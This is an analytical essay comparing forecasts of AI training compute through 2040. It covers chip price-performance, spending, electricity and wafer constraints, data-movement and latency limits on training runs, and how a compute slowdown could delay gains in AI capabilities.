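Other forecasts start from how many chips factories can make. The best known belongs to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25× a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. That rate is the product of two factors:

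- Chip efficiency grows 1.35× a year. This is an Epoch AI trend, which Dean applies to performance per unit of chip area and checks against Nvidia's plans.
- The total area of AI chips produced grows 1.65× a year. Dean expects capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double each year, but reduces this because both are becoming harder to make.

The leading company's share of the stock grows another 1.5× a year, so its compute grows 3.4× a year.

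Dean predicted that Nvidia's Rubin would do 6,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, six times as many as the H100. After adjusting for 2.4 times as much silicon, that is a 2.5-fold gain over three years, or 1.35× a year. The actual chip does about 4,000 trillion, so the forecast was too optimistic about 16-bit circuits. But it was too cautious about short formats, because Rubin is nearly nine times as fast as the H100 in bit-operations, which are closer to the measure Dean uses for the total stock.

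Dean expects a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow the growth of chip production from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. If efficiency kept growing 1.35× a year, total compute would then grow 1.7× a year. Better chips would supply 57% of that growth, up from 37%, even though they would be improving no faster than before.

The AI Futures Project has since lowered its 2025 forecast of 435 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by 2030. A draft of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the project's newer figure as 300 gigawatts. The published version extends that forecast to about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from about 30 at the start of 2026. In it, annual growth slows from 2.2× now to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because EUV lithography machines are in short supply.

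These forecasts measure compute in gigawatts, so they leave out chip improvement. The computing power of 370 gigawatts of data centres depends on how efficient the chips are. If efficiency grew 28% a year for five years, the work done per gigawatt would rise 3.4-fold, and at 40% a year it would rise 5.4-fold.

Europe 2031 checks its forecast against the number of EUV machines. It estimates that about 700 machines could produce 780–870 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031 if all their capacity went to AI, or 390–430 gigawatts if half did. But Enverus, an energy research company, expects AI's share of EUV capacity to rise only from 20–25% in 2025 to about 30% in 2030. At 30%, the machines would produce 230–260 gigawatts, which is less than the forecast requires even with the 30 gigawatts that already existed.

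The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, and that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is less than the roughly 1,300 terawatt-hours a year that 300 gigawatts of AI data centres would use at half load. If the IEA is right about electricity and efficiency grows 28–40% a year, AI compute would grow 10- to 16-fold in five years. Better chips would account for more than half of that growth, and so would matter far more than in the other forecasts.

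### Chip progress as a result of research

All these forecasts either assume a rate of chip improvement or leave it out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, instead makes the rate depend on research spending:

growth rate of *H* = θ × *H*^(−φ) × *R*^λ

Here *H* is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and *R* is spending on hardware research. The constant λ sets how much extra research helps. If φ is positive, progress gets harder as chips improve. Progress also slows as chips approach physical limits.

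For *H* to grow steadily, research spending has to grow too, and the growth rate of *H* equals λ/φ times that of *R*. If spending stops growing, chips continue to improve, but more slowly. Ignoring physical limits, a growth rate that starts at *g* falls after *t* years to

*g* / (1 + φ*gt*)

In Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law, transistor counts grow 35% a year and research effort grows about 7%, which implies that φ is about 0.2 if λ is 1. If research spending stayed flat, an improvement rate of 20–25% a year would fall to 14–17% after a decade.

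*GATE* gives no single forecast because users choose the constants. Its equation is still useful for the 2030s because it links chip progress to the spending that pays for it. The model also distinguishes better chip designs, which help only those who buy new chips, from better algorithms, which make every existing chip more useful.

### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that spending will slow even if investors remain optimistic. Because returns are uncertain, investors prefer to expand in steps and see whether each step pays off before funding the next. Larger steps take longer. A developer can buy tens of thousands of GPUs in about half a year, but building a data centre takes one to two years, a very large one up to three, and a new chip factory four to five.

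Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but these delays move the date to about 2035. Spending would then grow about 1.5× a year on average. The estimate is in dollars, so it doesn't include a rate of chip improvement. If chips improved 1.35× a year, the slowdown in spending growth from 2.2× to 1.5× would raise their share of the growth in compute from 28% to 42%.

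Lead times can shrink, though. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be half as large as it estimates. The argument applies to a company's total compute rather than to one training run, so developers could use more of their chips for training and delay the slowdown by a year or two.

### Do chips or spending matter more?

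The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledges that physical limits might slow GPU progress this decade, but forecasts "only a limited impact on scaling". Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while price-performance and energy efficiency had been improving about 30% a year. Most of the growth in compute had come from using more GPUs. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws the same conclusion from slightly different figures, with compute per dollar growing 1.35× a year.

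The arithmetic supports the panel for this decade. If chips had stopped improving in 2024 and everything else had continued, training compute would grow about 3.1× a year instead of 4×. By 2030 it would be about a fifth of what it would otherwise have been, and developers would reach the original 2030 level about 17 months late.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, considers what happens when spending stops rising. He compares the systems that trained frontier models, or soon would:

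| Year | System | 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ |

Computing power grows about 160-fold over four years, or 3.55× a year. The 2024 system cost $4–5 billion and the 2026 system $22–28 billion, an increase of 2.35× a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success.

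Once budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves. Nesov assumes an improvement of 1.4× a year, close to both Epoch AI's trend and his own comparison of the 2024 and 2026 systems. From 2022 to 2028, growth of 3.55× a year multiplies compute by 2,000. At 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years, until 2050.

The two arguments are compatible because they describe different periods. The panel was writing about a decade in which spending more than doubled each year, and Nesov about the years after that growth slows. The panel gave a similar date for the slowdown. It thought large technology companies could pay for training runs 100 to 1,000 times as large as those of 2024, but that larger ones might be harder to finance. At fourfold annual growth, developers would reach that range between 2027 and 2029.

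Attributing past growth to "more GPUs" is also partly misleading, because the number a developer can buy depends on their price. With a fixed budget, developers can get more chips mainly when chips become cheaper, so growth in compute depends heavily on the rate of chip improvement. At 1.2× a year instead of 1.4×, Nesov's second 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years.

One commenter on the post objected that chip production would keep growing too, and multiplied growth in performance per unit of chip area, 1.2× a year, by growth in the area produced, 1.3×, to get 1.56×. Nesov replied that total production does not determine what one company can afford, but he accepted that budgets would grow somewhat. The largest technology companies' annual investment was then three to four times that of the biggest projects of the dot-com boom 25 years earlier, after inflation. Similar growth after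 2028 would multiply his rate by about 1.1× a year, bringing it to 1.54×. Both agreed that about 1.55× a year was plausible for 2028–2045, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

The commenter and Nesov agree on the totals but attribute very different shares of the growth to chips, 41% and 78% respectively, because they use different units. If factories learn to make silicon more cheaply, a developer with a fixed budget benefits. The commenter counts that gain as more production, while Nesov counts it as better price-performance.

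Lower profit margins would make little difference. Nesov calculates that eliminating avoidable margins could cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60%, which would save 2.8 of the 22 years. If margins fell before 2030, the contrast with later decades would be even greater.

Another commenter raised a more serious problem, which is that chip companies pay for research out of sales, so progress might fall to nearly zero if spending on chips levels off. Nesov answered that semiconductor research takes many years to produce results, so the heavy investment of the 2020s may still help chips in the 2030s. He treats 1.4× as a reference point rather than a confident prediction. *GATE*'s equation suggests an outcome between the two, with progress slowing over a decade but not stopping.

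### How the forecasts compare with 2026

Spending and chip sales have mostly exceeded these forecasts. Most of the recent estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the planned site comes from Epoch AI's data on frontier data centres.

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million (Dean) | about 20 million sold, 12–16 million in use |
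| Growth of the world's AI compute in 2025 | 2.1× (Dean), 2.3× (*AI in 2030*) | about 3× |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion (Dean) | approaching $1 trillion a year |
| Growth in OpenAI's compute spending | 2.2× a year (Epoch AI, lead times) | about 3× in 2026 |
| Largest single site in 2028 | about 2 GW (Nesov) | 2.3 GW planned for May 2028 |
| Growth in chip performance per dollar | 1.3–1.4× a year | 1.49× a year, 2023 to 2025 |

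Dean forecast that spending would reach $1 trillion in 2027, which was about a year too late. Higher spending does not buy proportionally more compute, because memory has become expensive and hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in 2026. The expected slowdown from lead times has not appeared in OpenAI's spending either. But OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so the data centres it began using in 2026 result from decisions other companies made years earlier.

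The assumed rates of chip improvement have held up so far. Even without 4-bit arithmetic, the measured rate is about 40% a year, at the top of the forecasters' range. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that developers would train in 8 bits by 2030, which already looks too cautious because Nvidia has trained a large model mostly in 4 bits.

Nesov's $140 billion limit now looks too low for 2028. OpenAI internally forecasts data centre capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. At Nesov's estimate of $200 billion for 5 gigawatts, 12 gigawatts would cost about $480 billion. This capacity would be spread over many sites and also serve users, but it shows that investors will pay for more than he expected.

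Yet the same spending brings the end of rapid growth closer. Epoch AI notes that AI investment already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits and is close to 1% of world output. If it grew 70% a year, as those companies' investment recently has, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output.

Until now OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. They used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the total would have about 80% within five years. For their compute to grow 4× a year after that, AI investment would have to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth, and the evidence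 from 2026 is inconclusive on whether it will.

### Few forecasts model chips after 2030

The main forecasts use the following assumptions about hardware.

| Forecast | Chip improvement assumed | Basis | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.32× a year per dollar, up to a millionfold | judgement from past prices | 2100 | transformative AI around 2050 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.28× a year per watt, plus 2× from 8-bit numbers | trend since 2010 | 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible |
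| *AI in 2030* | 1.3× a year per dollar | Epoch AI trend | 2030 | about 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Dean | 1.35× a year per unit of area | Epoch AI trend and Nvidia's plans | 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents |
| Europe 2031 | none, counts gigawatts | n/a | 2031 | 370 GW |
| Epoch AI, lead times | none, counts dollars | n/a | 2035 | trillion-dollar cluster in 2035 |
| *GATE* | depends on research spending | growth equation | set by user | no single forecast |
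| Nesov | 1.4× a year per dollar | Epoch AI trend | 2050 | 2,000-fold growth from 2028 to 2050 |

Only Cotra and Nesov combine a stated rate of chip improvement with a horizon well past 2030. Neither rate comes from manufacturers' plans.

Two papers from 2026 also look further ahead. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* presents three scenarios to 2035 and divides the growth in each between energy and efficiency, which is a useful check on simple extrapolation. Nine more years at 4.2× a year, the paper's figure for past growth, would multiply training compute about 400,000-fold. If efficiency improved 40% a year, it would supply a factor of 21, and the energy for training would have to grow nearly 20,000-fold. Even the paper's optimistic scenario, which it treats as a stress test, is at or near the thermodynamic limit for conventional computing at room temperature. *Estimating the Scale of Digital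 Minds* varies how long production growth and price trends last. It also suggests that an energy shortage would redirect research towards efficiency, which might then improve faster.

Nesov doubts that anyone can predict chip progress decades ahead by adding up specific improvements, because the sources of past progress were hard to predict too. A commenter on his post estimated that performance per dollar will grow about 1.4× a year until 2045, by multiplying growth in performance per unit of area (1.25× a year) by growth in area per dollar (1.1×). For the first factor, the commenter assumed that transistor density grows 10–20% a year and that better designs add more. The second includes a fourfold gain from lower Nvidia margins, which Nesov rejected because those margins make up only about a quarter of a data centre's cost.

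The same method gives a lower figure when applied to the evidence on manufacturing and costs. Imec's roadmap has logic density growing 9–10% a year, and the commenter estimated that better design has added about 10% a year. Together, these give roughly 20% a year if silicon costs the same per unit of area. The total would be about 26% if silicon became 5% cheaper each year, as the commenter assumed, but wafer prices have been rising. The 20–26% range is close to what chips have achieved without shorter formats or new matrix units, and well below the 40% that Nesov uses for the 2030s and 2040s.

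## Training compute in 2040 under different rates of chip improvement

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the size Epoch AI judged feasible, and never raises its budget after that. Its training runs would still grow, because better chips would provide more computing per dollar. By 2040, chip improvement of 1.1× a year would multiply its training compute by 2.6, and improvement of 1.5× a year would multiply it by 58. These scenarios illustrate what the assumptions imply and are not predictions.

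### Flat and growing budgets

If run length and the share of peak performance stay the same, the financial formula gives

compute in 2040 = 2 × 10²⁹ × (*s* × *h*)¹⁰

where *s* is the yearly growth in spending and *h* is the yearly growth in operations per dollar. The table uses three rates for spending. A budget growing 1.1× a year is roughly what Nesov accepted for the years after 2028. Starting from a cluster with $200 billion of hardware, it would pay for one costing $520 billion in 2040. At 1.3× a year the 2040 cluster would cost $2.8 trillion, nearly 3% of today's world output.

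| Chip improvement per year | Roughly corresponds to | Flat spending | Spending grows 1.1× | Spending grows 1.3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | chips stop improving | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 5.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10³⁰ |
| 1.1× | gains from manufacturing alone | 5.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 1.2× | no shorter formats or new matrix units | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10³¹ |
| 1.35× | most published forecasts | 4.0 × 10³⁰ | 1.0 × 10³¹ | 5.5 × 10³¹ |
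| 1.5× | measured trend, 2023 to 2025 | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 3.0 × 10³¹ | 1.6 × 10³² |

If spending stays flat, training compute grows about 6-fold by 2040 with chips that improve 1.2× a year, and about 20-fold with chips that improve 1.35× a year. A developer with the slower-improving chips could still reach the 20-fold increase by raising its budget 12.5% a year, which would mean spending 3.2 times as much by 2040.

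These figures somewhat overstate the effect of better chips, because the table assumes that networking, buildings and energy get cheaper per operation as fast as chips do. Chips make up only about half the cost of a training run. If they improved 1.35× a year and everything else only 1.2×, a flat budget would buy 9.5 times as much compute in 2040, instead of 20 times.

### Keeping growth at fourfold a year

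For training compute to keep growing 4× a year, spending has to grow by 4 divided by the rate of chip improvement.

| Chip improvement per year | Spending growth needed per year | Spending growth over ten years | Cost of the 2040 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 3.6× | 400,000-fold | $81 quadrillion |
| 1.2× | 3.3× | 170,000-fold | $34 quadrillion |
| 1.35× | 3.0× | 52,000-fold | $10 quadrillion |
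| 1.5× | 2.7× | 18,000-fold | $3.6 quadrillion |

World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so even the cheapest of these clusters would cost more than 30 times that. Faster chip improvement would only slightly delay the point at which a single cluster costs more than today's world output, from 4.8 years at 1.1× a year to 6.3 years at 1.5×.

No plausible rate of chip improvement would make up for this. Under "Huang's law", the most favorable measure of Nvidia's progress, chips improve 2.4× a year. Even at that rate, training compute would grow only 3.1× a year if budgets grew 1.3× a year. Training compute will therefore grow much more slowly in the 2030s than it has since 2020, unless AI makes the world economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

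### Money, electricity or wafers

The tables assume that money is the main limit on training compute. If electricity or chip supply is the tighter limit, price-performance is the wrong measure of chip progress. Pilz and colleagues extended past trends to estimate that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and do 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. The hardware would cost $200 billion and the buildings about another $90 billion. At 40% of peak speed, this system would complete a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about nine months, which is consistent with the starting point used here.

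The next table holds one resource at its 2030 level and lets the others grow as needed.

| Binding constraint | Fixed amount | What has to improve | Slower case | Faster case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 billion of hardware | operations per dollar | 1.2× a year: 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.35× a year: 4.0 × 10³⁰ |
| Electricity | 9 gigawatts | operations per joule | 1.1× a year: 5.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.34× a year: 3.7 × 10³⁰ |
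| Chip supply | 220,000 wafers | operations per wafer | 1.08× a year: 4.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.19× a year: 1.1 × 10³⁰ |

In the slower case, a developer with a fixed budget can afford 6.2 times as much computing in 2040. If energy efficiency keeps improving 1.34× a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured for whole systems, the new cluster will need 3 gigawatts. If efficiency improves 1.1× a year, the cluster will need more than 21 gigawatts, and the supply of electricity may limit the developer before its budget does.

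Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint by 2030. They expect companies to spread training over several sites because 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, is more than any existing industrial site uses. For a developer limited to 9 gigawatts, cheaper chips add little compute. If efficiency improves 1.1× a year while price-performance improves 1.35×, the cost of filling a 9-gigawatt site with chips falls from $200 billion to $26 billion, but compute rises only 2.6-fold. Spending some of the savings on extra chips and running them all at 0.5 volts instead of 0.7 would at best double that compute.

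The wafer figure assumes that each 2030 chip contains four large dies, as Nvidia planned for Rubin Ultra. If a wafer holds 60 dies and 60% of them work, it yields nine chips. Two million chips therefore take about 220,000 wafers. Pilz and colleagues estimate that two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production in 2030, so a shortage of chips seems less likely than a shortage of electricity to stop a single developer that year. In the slower case, chips improve by 8% a year, as TSMC's plans imply. The faster case adds another 10% a year from better design.

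Shorter number formats raise operations per dollar, per joule and per wafer, so they help whether a developer is short of money, electricity or wafers. A cut in Nvidia's profit margin helps only a developer short of money, and a lower voltage helps only one short of electricity. If formats stop shrinking, developers lose the only kind of progress that helped in all three cases.

### Why more chips cannot always replace faster ones

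All these scenarios also assume that a developer can add chips without losing efficiency. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models how far this assumption holds.

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and update the model's weights, and the next batch cannot start until they finish. Within a step, the text also has to pass through the model's layers in order. Extra chips cannot shorten this sequence and can only share out the work inside it, which they can do in four ways:

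- In data parallelism, different chips process different parts of the batch and combine their corrections at the end of the step.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass results down the line.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the weights of a single layer and exchange results after almost every multiplication.
- Expert parallelism applies to models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and puts different groups of parameters on different chips.

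Developers combine these methods. For example, the language model Falcon-180B was trained on 4,096 GPUs, with the batch split 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the weights within each layer 8 ways.

Splitting the work further leaves each chip with a smaller block. The arithmetic in a block grows with its volume, while the data the chip must exchange grows with its surface area, so smaller blocks need more communication per operation. Larger models make this worse. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so ten times as many parameters require 100 times as much compute. Training in the same time then takes 100 times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much work, so each chip does a tenth as much work per step.

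Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs to find how large a run can get before its chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that a single GPU can sustain. For H100s in servers of eight, the limit was 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model that uses all its parameters for every token, and 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for one that uses only some. The older, slower A100 had a higher limit for the first type of model, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic sped up more than memory and network links from the A100 to the H100.

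Their equations show how the limit depends on the chip. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, it is proportional to

(*M* × *K*² / *C*²)²

where *M* is memory bandwidth, *K* is network bandwidth and *C* is arithmetic speed. If all three double, the limit rises fourfold, because the same run needs half as many chips. If only arithmetic speed doubles, the limit falls 16-fold. Since memory bandwidth has improved far more slowly than arithmetic, a forecast based on FLOP/s alone may overstate how much future chips can contribute to a single run.

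A training run can still grow past the limit, but further growth costs more. In this range, ten times as many chips deliver only about 4.6 to 5.6 times as much computing. A budget growing 1.3× a year would buy 14 times as many chips of the same kind by 2040, but they would deliver only six or seven times as much computing.

### The latency wall

Beyond a further point, adding chips achieves nothing, because each step takes a minimum time however many chips share it. Epoch AI gives a worked example with 120 layers, four million tokens per batch and a latency of 9 microseconds, the shortest time in which chips can complete one multiplication and exchange the results. Each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, so a step takes at least

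4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

A three-month training run could fit 1.8 billion such steps, which would process about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model would have nearly 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both limits rise with the square of the run's length, since a longer run allows both more steps and a larger model. A nine-month run would raise the efficiency limit to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and the latency wall to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The 2030 run would then be at the efficiency limit for H100-type systems. Almost every 2040 scenario would fall between the two limits, and the largest would nearly reach the latency wall.

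Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the estimates are uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, because small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The model leaves out chip failures, which makes it too optimistic. It also assumes servers of eight chips rather than Nvidia's newer 72-chip systems. In the simulations, linking all chips at the speed then available only within a server raised the limit for H100s 20-fold. Cutting every latency to a tenth raised it fivefold, and doing both raised it 2,500-fold. But a tenfold cut in latency is probably the most that engineers could achieve with technology similar to today's, and Epoch AI notes that since 2017 latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware.

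### Larger batches

Changing how models train may be easier than improving the links. If each batch contains more text, a run needs fewer steps, and each chip gets a larger block of work. The gain from this fades beyond what researchers call the critical batch size. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and once the estimate is accurate enough, more text adds little. In a common approximation, one step reduces the loss by

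maximum possible reduction / (1 + *b*₀/*b*)

where *b* is the batch size and *b*₀ is the critical batch size. A batch of exactly *b*₀ achieves half the maximum. Doubling it achieves two-thirds, so the step does a third more good for twice the computation.

The limits on training therefore depend on how fast the critical batch size grows with the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume this batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would raise the efficiency limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Under a 2024 formula from Zhang and colleagues, which Epoch AI also tested, the limit would be about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

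Later research mostly supports using larger batches. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rises during training, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that the number of steps needed at a given batch size depends on the amount of training data and very little on model size. Since larger runs normally use more data, they should be able to use larger batches. For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the formula from Zhang and colleagues would give a batch of about 180 million tokens, 45 times the size in Epoch AI's example. Nobody has trained a model at that scale, so this is a long extrapolation.

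Data movement is therefore more likely to reduce the efficiency of very large runs than to prevent them. Money may run out before data movement becomes the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### What slower growth would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay progress in AI capabilities. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. From 2019 to 2025, the time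 horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A* of the training methods. Better methods come from experiments, which also need compute:

growth of *A* per year ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

This has the same form as *GATE*'s equation for chips. *E* is the compute spent on experiments, and β determines how quickly progress gets harder, as φ does in *GATE*. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* soon grows at λ/β times that rate. A slowdown in compute therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

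The model also predicts that, with the same training methods, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. A single factor fitted both families well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. They estimate that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, so the researchers do not treat the test as decisive.

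The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Allowing for the levelling-off makes the delays longer, so that a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

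The forecast assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate, so slower chip progress would lengthen the delays. In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held in the 2030s and spending stayed flat, the time horizon would double every 1.7 years with chips improving 1.5× a year, 2.3 years at 1.35×, 3.8 years at 1.2× and 7.3 years at 1.1×.

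Recent progress does not fit the relationship well. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every four months, although compute was not growing much faster than before. METR's tasks have also become too easy to show whether the relationship still holds. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a working month is about ten times that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with measuring newer models.

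The main objection to the forecast is that it treats compute as the only input to research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software makes them better researchers, and progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. When they add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They assume research staff grows 1.6× a year, but AI could increase the amount of research work much faster. If research work grew fourfold a year, the slowdown under the same equation would be only about a third.

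There is now some evidence that AI is having this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and that it tentatively attributes 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

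Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% is too high. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

and finds that counting the extra compute lowers AI's share to less than half. In this model, quadrupling the labour alone makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both inputs makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so the size of the correction is uncertain.

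The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that better algorithms can advance capabilities even when hardware is limited, but notes that DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

The delays that Whitfill and colleagues estimate are therefore probably too long if AI takes over much of the research. A halt in compute growth would still slow progress, because AI systems doing research would use chips that could otherwise run experiments and training.
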